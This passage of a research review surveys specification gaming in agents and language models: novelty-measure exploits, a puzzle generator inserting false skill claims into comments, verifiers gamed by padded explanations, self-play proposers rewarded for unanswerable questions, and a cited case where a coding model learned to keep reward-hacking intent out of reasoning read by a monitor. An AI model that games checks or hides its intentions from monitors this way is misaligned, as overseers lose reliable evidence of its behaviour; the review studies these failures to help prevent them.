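None of these measures tests whether a policy did what a person intended. In Habitats, the Planner writes each aim in words before the Mutator turns it into code, so an experimenter could show people the description and a recording of the trained policy and ask whether they match. A cheetah that slid backwards on its belly might score well under the code for a backward gallop without matching the description. Bolouri and colleagues acknowledge that, outside controlled simulations, automatically written objectives could produce unintended goals or exploit flaws in evaluation,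 and they recommend human approval before deployment.

### Rewarding novelty

Novelty search keeps one fixed rule but drops any measure of success. Lehman and Stanley (2011) argued for it in *Abandoning Objectives* using a simulated robot in a maze. The usual approach rewards the robot for ending close to the exit. In a deceptive maze, some dead ends are close to the exit in a straight line, while the real route first leads away from the exit.

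Novelty search instead rewards a robot for ending up where few earlier robots did. If $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$ are the $k$ most similar behaviours found so far, the novelty of a behaviour $x$ is its average distance from them:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}(x, \mu_i).$$

Under novelty search, a robot earns little reward for reaching a dead end that many robots have already reached. In the harder of two mazes, novelty search found the exit in 39 of 40 runs, while a search that rewarded closeness to the exit found it in 3.

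This is a striking result about search, but the robots in the dead ends had not found a way to score higher than they would have by reaching the exit. They were stuck, like POET's frozen walkers. The closed maze also helped novelty search, because a robot that keeps visiting new places inside it must eventually reach the exit. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall, robots could keep finding new places by wandering ever further away, and novelty search lost most of its advantage.

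A search for novelty needs a measure of what counts as different, and agents can exploit that measure. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which Batra and colleagues searched for varied ways for a simulated humanoid to walk, distinguishing them by the share of time each foot spent on the ground. The researchers assumed that a share of zero was impossible. When they removed the rule that ended a trial once the torso dropped too low, the humanoid fell over and pushed itself along on its hips with its feet in the air. Researchers who wanted walking would not welcome this result, though it might please those curious about movement in general.

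Dharna and colleagues' collection also includes a clearer case of gaming, from Whidden's 2024 attempt to train an agent to play Pokémon Red. Progress in the game can take tens of thousands of actions, so Whidden added a reward for seeing new screens. The program stored shrunken screen images. If the current screen didn't closely match any of them, the program rewarded the agent and added the screen to the stored images.

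At first this worked, and the agent soon left its starting room. It then stopped exploring and stayed in one part of the first town, where animated flowers, moving water and people walking about kept combining into new screens. Ten independent elements with four positions each, for example, can form more than a million different pictures. The agent could see new screens much more easily by staying there than by travelling to the next town.

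The reward in this case changed constantly, because each screen gave a reward only the first time the agent saw it. The exploit lasted because the rule for measuring novelty stayed the same and rewarded a new arrangement of petals as if it were a new place. Whidden solved the problem by requiring a larger difference between screens, and the agent then explored the rest of the map.

Language models can exploit a reward for diversity in a similar way. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) describes a model rewarded for answering school mathematics problems correctly and for giving varied responses. The model learned to write the correct answer and then add random text. When diversity counted only to the extent that a response resembled the question, the model switched to random text that was superficially related to the question. The problem did not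 arise when a reward model scored the whole response instead of only the final answer.

### Asking a language model what is interesting

Hand-written measures of novelty keep failing in this way, so *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) replaces them with a language model's judgement. They argue that people write constantly about what they find interesting or dull, so a model trained on that writing should have learned the difference.

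OMNI chooses which task an agent should practise next. It first estimates learning progress by comparing the agent's recent success rate on each task with a slower-moving average. Tasks whose success rate is changing get more practice. Given the tasks the agent can already do, a language model then labels the others as interesting or boring. OMNI multiplies the sampling weight of each boring task by 0.001.

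The main test used Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The researchers took 15 tasks they considered interesting, such as collecting wood. They added 90 boring variants that changed only the quantity, and 1,023 tasks that the agent could never complete.

| How the system chose tasks | Tasks learned, interesting or boring | Interesting tasks learned (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 |
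| By learning progress | 55 | 9 |
| By learning progress and interest (OMNI) | 82 | 14 |

These are medians over ten runs. OMNI did almost as well as a version that used the researchers' own labels, and it still worked when the boring tasks were synonyms or combinations of interesting ones. But the test was fairly easy for a language model, because the prompt included examples of the right kind of choice and "collect seven wood" is plainly a variation on "collect wood".

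In a simulated kitchen, GPT-4 both invented and judged the tasks, and wrote code to check whether the agent had completed each one. Agents learned 13 tasks this way, compared with 2 when the system added random tasks and chose among them by learning progress. The researchers tested each method on its own tasks, so some of the gap reflects GPT-4's choice of easier tasks.

GPT-4's code could also fail to test everything in the task description. For the task "recognize and locate the coffee machine", the code checked only that the machine was visible, so an agent that happened to face the right way would pass.

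### Gaming the judge of interest

Zhang and colleagues expected their language-model judge to develop faults once something was trained to satisfy it. If a task generator learned to produce whatever the model rated as interesting, its ratings might stop being a good guide. Their experiments put little such pressure on the judge, because the agent was rewarded for completing tasks and the language model that proposed tasks in the kitchen environment did not learn from its own judgments.

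In a follow-up, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), one language model writes new tasks and environments as code, and a separate check assesses whether each new task is interestingly different from the most similar ones in an archive. Later tasks build on accepted ones, so a kind of task that wrongly passes the check could spread through the archive.

Dharna and colleagues report an example from ACES, a system designed to fill an archive with programming puzzles covering every combination of ten skills. ACES relied on a labelling model to decide which skills each puzzle required. In a test that began with only three puzzles, the puzzle generator started adding comments at the top of its code that claimed skills the puzzle didn't use. The labelling model repeated these claims, and the archive filled with simple scripts labelled as requiring skills they didn't need. The researchers stopped this by showing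 the labelling model only the code, without the comments. The selection of archived puzzles was enough to produce this behaviour, even though no training signal rewarded the generator for deception.

A judge can also have a bias that a generator could learn to exploit. Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Interest*, asked 63 people and 12 language models to rate competition mathematics problems for interest and difficulty. The models' average interest ratings matched people's fairly well, with a squared correlation between 0.48 and 0.78. The same measure between two halves of the human raters was 0.72, so the best models did about as well as could be expected.

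But the models seemed to have different reasons. The squared correlation between interest and difficulty averaged 0.47 for an individual person and was at least 0.9 for reasoning models. A system that optimised for such a model's interest could therefore produce problems that are hard but not interesting. This part of the study used only 18 problems, two of them controls, and newer models may differ. Mishra and colleagues found that pooling four models matched the spread of human opinion better than nearly any single model did. Pooling might also make the judge harder to fool, at least when the models don't share a bias, but the study did not test this.

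Even a good judge of interest does not stop an agent from exploiting a faulty check elsewhere in the system. Dharna and colleagues report that Klissarov and colleagues turned a language model's judgments of progress in the dungeon game NetHack into an intrinsic reward. The task was to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down, and the agent passed the game's check an unprecedented 40% of the time without leaving the first level. It killed and ate a yellow mould that causes hallucinations, which made nearby monsters change appearance at random until one looked like the Oracle, and the check counted this as success.

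Earlier methods had not found the exploit. The researchers suspected that the inner reward had made their agent explore better, and so made it more likely to find rare features of the game. Improving the inner objective may therefore have made the agent more likely to game the fixed outer one, although a single case with no matched control is not enough to establish this.

Zhang and colleagues suggest correcting the model that judges interestingness with fresh human ratings as often as necessary. That would address faults that people can recognise, and people would again help decide what the system should pursue.

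## Language models trained against a judge that changes with them

Developers of language models already correct learned judges with fresh human ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the language model (the policy) to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Developers can train the reward model once and freeze it, or update it with new comparisons as the policy changes. Updating it changes how responses are scored, whereas introducing new opponents or environments does not.

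A changing judge usually also receives new information, such as more human labels or correct answers to some problems. That information might have reduced gaming just as well if developers had used it another way. A study therefore supports changing judges only to the extent that the change itself, rather than the information, reduced gaming.

### Why a frozen judge stops working

A reward model learns from people's ratings of responses that the policy wrote before training. As training changes the policy, the reward model has to score text unlike anything people rated, and it overrates some of that text. Because the policy is trained to get high scores, it learns to write more of the overrated text.

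Suppose a judge scores good answers 0.8 but scores one kind of bad answer 1.0. Before training, the policy writes that kind of answer once in 1,000 responses, so the judge is rarely wrong. Training makes the policy write it more and more often, until the same judge is wrong about nearly every response.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes how optimising a fixed reward model almost always raises that model's score, but improves true quality only for an initial period, after which quality often falls. Researchers call this overoptimisation. Because human ratings are expensive, they often study it using a much larger "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labels the comparisons used to train the smaller reward model, and later scores the policy's responses to show whether they improved.

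### Seven faulty verifiers and an exact one

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) chose a task in which a program can calculate the true score, so they needed no gold model. They trained a 4-billion-parameter language model to explain access-control decisions. A list of rules allows or blocks each request based on ten facts about it, such as the tool and the user's role. There are only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can check them all and list exactly which facts were enough to determine a decision.

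An explanation's true score combines precision (the share of cited facts that mattered) with recall (the share of deciding facts it cited). An explanation loses points for being too long or stating the wrong decision. The researchers built seven verifiers, each with one fault, and trained the model against each for 150 steps. The exact verifier scored every response, but its scores did not affect training. The model's true score started at 0.731.

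| Verifier used in training | Fault | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Stale | One rule is missing | 0.875 and 0.840 |
| Language model | Another model decides which facts the explanation cites | 0.865 |
| Coarse | Cannot tell some similar facts apart | 0.844 and 0.806 |
| Outcome only | Checks the decision and ignores the reasons | 0.714 |
| Recall only | Does not penalise irrelevant facts | 0.692 |
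| Noisy | Misreads whether each fact was cited 15% of the time | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| Sufficiency | Checks only whether the cited facts are enough to fix the decision | 0.667 and 0.639 |

Where the table gives two scores, they come from separate runs. The model gamed the sufficiency verifier most clearly. Citing every fact is always enough to determine the decision, so the model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight facts when three were enough. In the first run, its final score was 0.940 from the faulty verifier and 0.667 from the exact one.

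The outcome-only verifier failed for a different reason. The model already gave the right decision almost every time, so its responses all earned the same reward, and 137 of the 150 steps provided no training signal. The stale and coarse verifiers did little harm because they still ranked explanations in nearly the right order, and this training method relies mainly on how responses to the same prompt compare. The language-model judge also did no measurable harm, though it was tested in only one run. A frozen judge can therefore work if its rankings are good enough.

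Arunkumar and colleagues could partly predict these results before training. They measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two prepared explanations (21% of the time for sufficiency and 3% for one coarse verifier) and whether it tended to score too high or too low. Among verifiers with the same rate of ranking errors, those that scored too high did more damage because they rewarded something the model could learn to do more of.

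The size of the drop in true score is much less certain. In ten further runs with different software, models and settings, training on the sufficiency verifier always ended with a lower true score than training on the exact one, and the gap was clear in seven. But the gap ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original runs, and none of the explanations the researchers tested accounted for why it was smaller.

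### When accepted errors spread

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) works out when errors in a fixed verifier lead to gaming. It assumes that the verifier accepts every correct response and also some wrong ones. If $p$ is the share of responses that the verifier accepts and $q$ is the share of accepted responses that are wrong, then the share of correct responses is $p(1-q)$. If training raises $p$ from 0.5 to 0.6 while $q$ rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the reward rises by 10 percentage points but the share of correct responses falls from 45% to 42%.

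To find out when $q$ grows, they divide responses into correct ones ($G$), accepted errors ($H$) and rejected ones ($N$). For each group, let $s$ be the direction in which to change the model's parameters to make that group more likely (the gradient of its log-probability). At any moment in training, $q$ grows if and only if

$$(s_H - s_G) \cdot (s_G - s_N) + q\,\|s_H - s_G\|^2 > 0.$$

The left-hand product, which Moya and colleagues call leakage, is positive when learning to prefer correct responses over rejected ones also makes accepted errors more likely relative to correct responses. For example, learning to write code in the format the tests expect could raise the probability of programs with hard-coded answers more than that of real solutions. The remaining term, hack bias, is never negative, and it grows with $q$ if the directions stay the same. Accepted errors that have become common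 therefore tend to become more common, unless leakage is negative enough to outweigh hack bias.

Moya and colleagues also prove that nobody can reliably detect these errors from the training record alone. Suppose a verifier accepts two kinds of response, A and B, only one of which is correct. The verifier gives the same rewards whichever one is correct, so training runs identically and the record doesn't show which it is. A correction that suppresses B and keeps A helps if A is correct and does harm if B is.

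The proof concerns a fixed verifier, but the same reasoning applies to a judge that updates itself using only its own past scores and the policy's responses. Such an update adds no information about which accepted responses are wrong. It may still help if the judge's scores are mostly right and it generalises well from them, but this is not guaranteed.

### Retraining on new comparisons

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured what happens when each round of training uses new labels. They ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy, mostly using 70-million-parameter reward models. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model, used in place of human labellers, labelled pairs of the latest policy's responses to 1,000 instructions. They then trained a new reward model on these labels and trained a policy against it.

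The first round serves as the control with a frozen judge. Its policy's gold score collapsed below zero once the policy reached a KL divergence of about 200 from its starting point. Policies trained in the fourth round, which restarted from the original model, kept positive gold scores even far from that model. The improvement levelled off after about three rounds, and slight overoptimisation remained.

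Reward models that learned from the pooled comparisons of all four rounds did best, but they had four times as many labels as the first reward model. The extra labels can't be the whole explanation, because reward models that learned only from the newest 1,000 instructions had no more data than the first, and the policies trained against them also avoided the collapse. These reward models had labels on the kind of response that a trained policy writes, so the gain seems to come from new information about those responses. Every retrained judge in the study got new labels, so the results don't show what changing the judge would achieve without them.

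Improving the judge also did not fix a policy that had already gone wrong. Wolf and colleagues got the most reliable results by restarting the policy from the original model in each round. When they instead continued from the previous round's policy, its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. Long training had made the policy's responses less varied, so later training had fewer distinct responses to learn from. Developers who retrain a judge after noticing an exploit may therefore have to discard some of the policy's training too.

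These results probably overstate somewhat how well human feedback would work. The same gold model supplied the labels and measured success, so the labels matched the measure. Human labelers can be fooled, as they were by the agent that only appeared to grasp an object.

### Updating the judge and the model together

Developers can update the judge at every training step instead of waiting for a new round. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) does this for mathematics problems with known answers. Its reward model takes the problem, the reference answer and the policy's response, and estimates whether the response is correct.

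They correct it with a simple rule-based checker that extracts the final answer and compares it with the reference. In a preliminary test, 96% of the responses this checker accepted were correct, but it accepted only 63% of the correct responses, because it often failed to read answers in unusual formats. Each Cooper step works as follows:

1. The policy writes several responses to each problem, and the reward model scores them.
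2. The policy trains on those scores.
3. The system picks a response that the rule-based checker accepts, and another language model rewrites it so that it reaches a wrong answer.
4. The reward model trains to score the original above the altered version.

Hong and colleagues compared this with freezing the reward model and with using only the rule-based checker. The figures are average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

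| Judge during training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 54.9% | 38.5% |
| Frozen reward model | 38.9% | 24.8% |
| Rule-based checker alone | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Updated reward model (Cooper) | 58.0% | 42.7% |

Training against the frozen reward model made both policies worse than before. In the Qwen run, the reward jumped to nearly the maximum at around step 120, just as accuracy on one benchmark collapsed. (The five scores listed for that run average 29.2%, not the 38.9% that Hong and colleagues report, so the true drop may be larger.) With Cooper, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy kept rising.

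Cooper beat the frozen judge by 19 points on Qwen, but the rule-based checker alone beat it by nearly as much, so most of the gain can be traced to the checker's verdicts. Cooper led the checker by about half a point for each policy. In this experiment, combining the checker with a judge that changes therefore accounts for at most that half point.

The updates also hardly changed the reward model's accuracy on a standard test of verifiers, which stayed close to 89.7% throughout training. Training collapsed with the frozen judge and progressed steadily with the updated one, even though their accuracy was about the same. A judge's accuracy on ordinary responses evidently doesn't predict well how reliable it will remain when a policy trains against it.

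Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, removed the outside checker. Their method, SAVE, starts with a reward model trained on preference data. The reward model also estimates the average score that the current policy will get on each prompt. SAVE treats responses that score well above this average as good examples and those well below it as bad ones, ignores the rest, and trains the reward model to separate the two groups more clearly.

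This is the cleanest test here of changing the judge without giving it new labels. The judge's average accuracy on six reward-model benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3%. Policies trained with the improved judge also did better. Their win rate rose from 51.7% to 54.2% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 30.2% to 33.9% on Arena-Hard, both of which use other language models as judges. These gains are modest, but they come from outside tests, so the judge did more than become more confident in its existing judgments.

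SAVE could still reinforce the reward model's mistakes. If the reward model overrates padded answers, those answers land in the good group, and the update trains it to rate them even higher. Wang, Wu and colleagues interpret the process as a contest in which the policy exposes the reward model's weaknesses and the updates repair them. But the labels for those repairs come from the reward model itself, so the updates minimise inconsistency with its own earlier ratings. Their interpretation also assumes that the reward model's training loss rises where its ratings are wrong, which may not be true when it is confident in a wrong rating.

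### Setting the judge against the model

*Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2023) trains a reward model and a policy against each other. The reward model learns to widen the gap between its scores for trusted "golden" responses and its scores for the policy's responses, while the policy learns to raise the scores of its responses. They alternate, each training for one pass through the data while the other stays fixed. The reward model is also trained to fit a set of real preference comparisons, which limits how far it can drift from human judgement.

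This gives the judge an incentive, which rival boats in CoastRunners would lack, to penalise exploits that don't appear in the golden responses. If the policy starts padding its answers and the golden responses have no padding, the judge can widen the gap between their scores by penalising padding. Nobody has to notice or label the exploit, because the information comes from the golden responses, which the judge can keep comparing with whatever the policy writes next.

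The incentive becomes less useful as the policy improves. Once the policy's responses are as good as the golden ones, the judge can widen the gap only by penalising harmless differences, such as a preference for shorter paragraphs. If a response is better than the golden one, the judge's training label is wrong. The golden responses also have to cover the behaviour that matters, because the judge can't use a flaw they share with the policy's responses to tell the two apart. A useful control would be a reward model trained to distinguish the golden responses from the starting policy's and then frozen, because it would have the same trusted examples but could not adapt.

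### Rewriting the rubric

In open-ended tasks such as writing a research report, there may be no single right answer to check. Developers can instead give a judge a rubric, a list of criteria with weights. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, trained an 8-billion-parameter research model with rubrics that change during training. If a judge gives response $y$ a mark $J_k(y)$ of 0, 0.5 or 1 on criterion $k$, and the criterion has weight $w_k$, the response's score is

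$$S(y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k J_k(y)}{\sum_{k:\,w_k > 0} w_k}.$$

Criteria for bad behaviour have negative weights. For example, if copying sources word for word has a weight of −1, a response that does this but also fully meets two criteria with weights of 2 and 1 scores $(2 + 1 - 1)/3 = 0.67$.

A language model searches the web and writes initial criteria for each question, and these stay in use throughout training. At each step, the same model also reads several of the policy's responses and their search results, then adds criteria for new strengths and faults. One real example of a fault is copying, which a policy can use to make its citations look more accurate. The system then deletes any added criterion on which all the responses get the same mark. From the remaining added criteria, it keeps a limited number that best separate the responses.

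When Shao and colleagues used only the initial criteria, average performance on three benchmarks was up to two points lower, and the gap widened as training went on. The benchmarks had their own rubrics, written or checked by people, so the policy wasn't graded by the rubrics it trained on. This is one of the better direct comparisons with a frozen judge, although the effect is small. Over a longer run, reinforcement learning raised the model's average on four benchmarks by nearly 12 points, so most of the improvement probably didn't depend on rewriting the criteria.

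The two-point difference also doesn't show whether rewriting the rubrics or adding new information helped, because the added criteria drew on facts that the policy had found while searching. Policies trained with fixed rubrics averaged 56.7 when the rubrics were based on a web search and 55.6 when the language model wrote them from memory, so such facts matter. In another run, Shao and colleagues replaced the GPT models that wrote and applied the rubrics with Qwen3-8B, the model the policy had started from. The policy still gained 4.4 points from reinforcement learning, compared with 5.7 under the GPT judges, so the method doesn't seem to need a judge much stronger than the policy.

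The system never deletes its initial criteria, but it drops any later criterion on which every response gets the same mark. This may be a weakness. Once the policy stops copying its sources, the system drops the criterion for copying, and copying could then return, much as exploits return in the worked example when testers go back to ordinary tests. The system would also drop the criterion if every response copied.

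*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) has a similar aim. It updates the evaluator so that the scores for the policy's current responses stay clearly different, which keeps training from stalling the way it did under the outcome-only verifier. But an evaluator can give clearly different scores and still rank responses wrongly. The sufficiency verifier, for example, sometimes scored padded explanations higher than precise ones.

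### Settling on a shared exploit

Retraining a judge on the policy's own responses can also make the judge worse. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) calls this alignment collapse. The policy exploits a blind spot in the judge, the resulting responses become the judge's next training data, and retraining on them strengthens the error. In the paper's small-scale experiments, this was particularly likely when the judge was too simple to represent what people wanted.

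This could happen when people compare pairs of responses. Suppose the policy has started to pad every answer. People then see two padded answers at a time and choose the more accurate one. Their choices contain no information about whether padding is bad, because they never see an unpadded answer. A judge trained only on these comparisons may even learn to associate padding with good answers.

Gauthier and colleagues trace the problem to short-sighted training. Standard methods treat the judge as fixed during each update, although the policy's responses will affect what the judge learns next. A policy that took this into account would maximise a different reward. If the judge learns by reducing its squared error, their result can be written as

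$$\tilde{r} = r - k\,(r - U),$$

where $r$ is the judge's current score for a response, $U$ is the response's true quality, and $k$ measures how much retraining on that response would shift the scores the policy gets overall. Suppose an exploit has $r = 0.9$ and $U = 0.2$, and an honest answer has 0.7 for both. The short-sighted policy chooses the exploit. If $k = 0.5$, the exploit is worth only $0.9 - 0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.55$ to a policy that looks ahead, so it chooses the honest answer.

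Their remedy, foresighted policy optimization, adds an approximation of this correction to the policy's training without needing to know $U$. It prevented collapse in simple simulations, and with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model it produced better responses than standard repeated RLHF. Both methods retrain the judge, so the gain comes from the correction. The correction could backfire if the labels are wrong, because in practice the labels determine $U$. A policy that can mislead its raters would then gain extra reward for responses that train the judge to repeat the raters' mistake.

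Wolf and colleagues found improvement where Gauthier and colleagues predict collapse, but the two results are compatible. In Wolf's most successful version, the policy restarted each round while the reward model kept training on all the earlier comparisons, including responses written before any exploit had spread. As in Avida and Core War, keeping old cases in use seems to matter as much as adding new ones.

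A policy can also respond to a better judge by hiding its reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys the evidence that policies and judges adapt to each other's weaknesses. It describes a 2025 experiment by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues in which a monitor read a coding model's reasoning to catch reward hacking. Once the monitor's verdicts became part of training, the model learned to keep its intentions out of its written reasoning while still exploiting the tests. Developers who relied on the monitor alone would have concluded that the hacking had stopped.

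### Fresh labels, audits and unseen judges

Labels from outside the loop are the most direct protection against joint drift. Wang, Tian and colleagues cite work on URPO in which a model's self-generated rewards often failed to produce a reliable judge, and conclude that such systems still need human preference data. SAVE's success is consistent with this, because its reward model had learned from preference data before it began to train itself. But new human labels help only if people can recognise the exploit and some of the responses they compare don't use it.

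When correctness is a matter of fact, developers can audit a sample of the responses that the verifier accepted. Moya and colleagues left the verifier unchanged and used such audits to correct the policy's training, pushing it away from errors the verifier had accepted and towards correct responses. In their language-model experiment, the verifier's reward had been rising while correctness fell, and the correction reversed the fall.

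New information can therefore reduce gaming even when the judge stays fixed, while SAVE suggests that a changing judge can bring a modest improvement without new labels. These experiments used different tasks and models, so their effect sizes aren't comparable. A direct test would compare three training runs, each given the same number of audits or human labels. The first run would use them to train a better judge before the start and then freeze it, the second to update the judge during training, and the third to correct the policy while leaving the judge unchanged. An exact verifier like the one Arunkumar and colleagues built could then measure how much gaming remained in each run.

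Scoring the finished policy with judges it never trained against can also expose an exploit that its own judge rewards. This works only if the new judges don't have the same weakness. Two language models may both give higher scores to long answers, for instance, which is why AlpacaEval 2 adjusts its win rates for length.

Even an exact score can fail to reveal an exploit when the task changes. Arunkumar and colleagues tested their trained models on real access-control policies that the models had never seen. The model that had learned to pad still did so, citing nearly every fact available. Its combined score of 0.779 was the highest in the test, because citing almost everything on those policies lowered precision only slightly and raised recall a lot. The padding was visible only in the separate figures for recall, which was 0.965, and precision, which tied for the lowest in the group.

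## Language models that set their own problems

Developers can also let a language model write the problems it trains on. A proposer writes tasks, a solver attempts them, and reinforcement learning trains both, so the tasks change as the solver improves. The proposer and solver can be two models or one model with two prompts. The main attraction is that people no longer have to write and label problems. This setup is also an autocurriculum, so if tests that change reduce specification gaming, it might reduce gaming too.

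Designers usually reward the proposer for tasks of moderate difficulty, because a solver learns nothing from tasks that it always or never gets right. Rutherford and colleagues chose levels by learnability for much the same reason. However, a solver's answers can also disagree because a question has no right answer, so the proposer can earn this reward with flawed questions.

### Earning the difficulty reward with a coin toss

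Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, have the solver answer each new question ten times. R-Zero has no answer key, so the solver's most common answer counts as correct. If a share $s$ of the answers match it, the proposer earns

$$r = 1 - 2\left|s - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|,$$

minus a penalty for repetition. The reward is 1 when half the answers agree and 0 when they all do.

Suppose the proposer asks whether a coin that nobody has seen landed heads or tails. The solver can only guess. In ten independent guesses, the more common answer appears about 6.2 times on average, and the proposer receives an average reward of about 0.75. A sound question that the solver gets right nine times out of ten earns the proposer only 0.2. R-Zero then trains the solver on questions where three to seven of the ten answers agree, and about 89% of coin-toss questions would pass that filter.

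When the question is about a coin flip, training rewards the solver for whichever guess was more common. If the solver learns to say heads every time, the proposer stops getting a reward for that question, but it can still get one by finding another question that splits the solver's answers. A question with a missing condition or an ambiguous definition can also split them.

### How the questions and labels decay

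R-Zero trains two copies of one model in turn, one to propose questions and the other to answer them. After three rounds, Qwen3-4B's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks had risen from 42.6 to 49.9. It rose only to 45.0 when the proposer was left untrained, so adapting the questions helped. When both copies were trained, performance fell in the fourth round, and the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after the first.

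The voted answers became less accurate as training went on.

| Source of the voted answers | Who checked them | Accuracy in round 1 | Accuracy later |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero | GPT-4o | 79% | 63% (round 3) |
| R-Zero | Gemini | 71% | 42% (round 4) |
| A similar system with no memory of past errors | People | 83% | 65% (round 5) |

The last row comes from *Learning What to Practice* (2026), where adding a memory of the solver's past errors raised the round-five figure to 72%. The two automatic checkers gave different levels for R-Zero (Gemini's figure for round three was 49%), but both showed a steady fall. When one model played both roles in R-Zero, accuracy fell from 63% at the start to 34% by round four.

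Some of this decay occurred because the questions got harder, as intended. The solver saved after round one scored 59% on that round's questions but 47% on round three's. Huang and colleagues also doubt that wrong labels fully explain the collapse, because the smallest model began to decline when 71% of its labels were right, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving at 49%. They suggest that training a model only on data it generated may also reduce variety and amplify its biases.

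In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for the kind of question the coin-toss argument predicts. They had GPT-5.6 Sol check 200 questions from each round of R-Zero for contradictions, missing conditions and ambiguity. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. The drop doesn't prove that the proposer was gaming its reward, since harder problems are also harder to state correctly.

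In round five, the filter lowered the share of valid questions further, to 27.6%, although Huang and colleagues had described it as a form of quality control. Those figures imply that an invalid question was about 1.7 times as likely as a valid one to pass. The filter still raised benchmark scores over three rounds, presumably because it also removed questions that were too easy.

Li, Huang and colleagues tested whether invalid questions do harm by training the same model on two sets of 1,273 questions. Both sets contained the same 766 valid questions. The other 507 were invalid in one set, and GPT-5.6 Sol had repaired them in the other. Training raised the model's score from 46.2 to 49.9 with the repaired questions, but only to 46.5 with the invalid ones.

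R-Zero's penalty for repetition had a loophole too. It grouped questions by shared wording, so a proposer could avoid most of the penalty by rephrasing one problem or changing its numbers. By round five, three types of problem made up 59.5% of a sample, and the penalty's grouping method split the largest type into 22 groups. If a type fills 30% of a batch, the penalty for each copy is 0.3 when all the copies are in one group, but only about 0.014 when they are spread evenly over 22. As with the agent that kept finding new screens in Pokémon, the measure of novelty counted superficial changes as new.

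The alternative, R-Quest, first trains the solver to reject invalid questions, using labels from GPT-5.6 Sol. The proposer then loses reward if more than half of the solver's responses mark a question as invalid. A frozen copy of the original model also compares each question with eight others and withholds the reward if it finds the same type of problem among them. After ten rounds, R-Quest scored 51.9. R-Zero scored 34.6, well below the untrained model.

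Removing the validity check also made R-Quest collapse in the later rounds, while removing the novelty check caused only a mild decline. Freezing the validity judge lowered the best mathematics score from 51.6 to 49.9, so updating it seems to help. But the updated judge also continued to train on the original labelled examples, which made up a small share of each round's training data. By round ten, the check rejected 86% of the invalid questions in a held-out set, but the reported accuracy implies that it also rejected about 40% of the valid ones.

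Collapse doesn't always come this early. *MM-Zero* (2026) trains models that read images on problems they make themselves. Average accuracy rose from 50.7% before training to 56.6% after five rounds, and was still rising.

### The same collapse on fixed problems

R-Zero changes its problems and its labels together, so either could cause the collapse. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) kept the problems fixed. They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on existing problem sets, the largest containing 17,398 problems, and rewarded each answer that matched the most common of 32 answers. On the largest set, the source of the labels made a large difference.

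| Labels for the problems | What happened |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | Accuracy kept improving gradually |
| The current model's vote | Accuracy rose just as fast at first, peaked after 400 to 600 steps, then collapsed |
| The original model's vote, recorded before training | Similar gains, with much more stable training |

At the collapse, the reward jumped while accuracy on unseen problems fell. The model had started to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This is specification gaming, since identical answers always agree, even when they are wrong. In one example from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose but gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to an unrelated physics problem and got full reward both times.

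Recorded votes prevent this because the model can no longer influence them. A recorded vote can be wrong, but it rewards only one answer to a given problem, so answering 0 to everything earns little reward. A frozen reward model gives much less protection because it also scores new kinds of response that nobody has checked.

The vote can also fail on individual problems. Suppose 40% of a model's answers to a problem are right and 45% share the same mistake. A large enough sample will usually favour the mistake, and training will then make it more common. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this kind of reward drives the probability of the most common answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) is more optimistic and tries to explain when voted rewards can replace verified ones, but it too describes the conditions for success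 as unsettled.

*Co-rewarding* (2025) found the same collapse in three other models trained on a fixed set of mathematics problems. Adding rephrased versions of the problems to the training kept the accuracy of the vote stable. In principle a model could still answer 0 to both versions, so rephrasing probably makes the shortcut harder to learn without removing it.

Two further results from Shafayat and colleagues suggest that an autocurriculum could make gaming worse. Training on the easiest third of the problems significantly delayed the gaming, whereas a proposer is rewarded for moving away from easy problems. When the model trained on just 30 problems, it settled on an answer to each one and its accuracy didn't collapse. Shafayat and colleagues conjecture that a steady supply of new problems encourages a single shortcut that works on all of them. This agrees with van der Weij and colleagues'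 prediction that varied training favours general strategies, although the small set also differed from the large ones in ways other than variety.

### Running the program instead

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the vote with a Python interpreter. One model both sets and solves the tasks. Each task comes from a short program, an input, and the output that Python produces. The solver is given part of this and has to supply the rest.

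| Task | What the solver sees | What it must supply | How Python checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Program and input | Output | Compares it with the real output |
| Abduction | Program and output | A possible input | Runs the program on that input |
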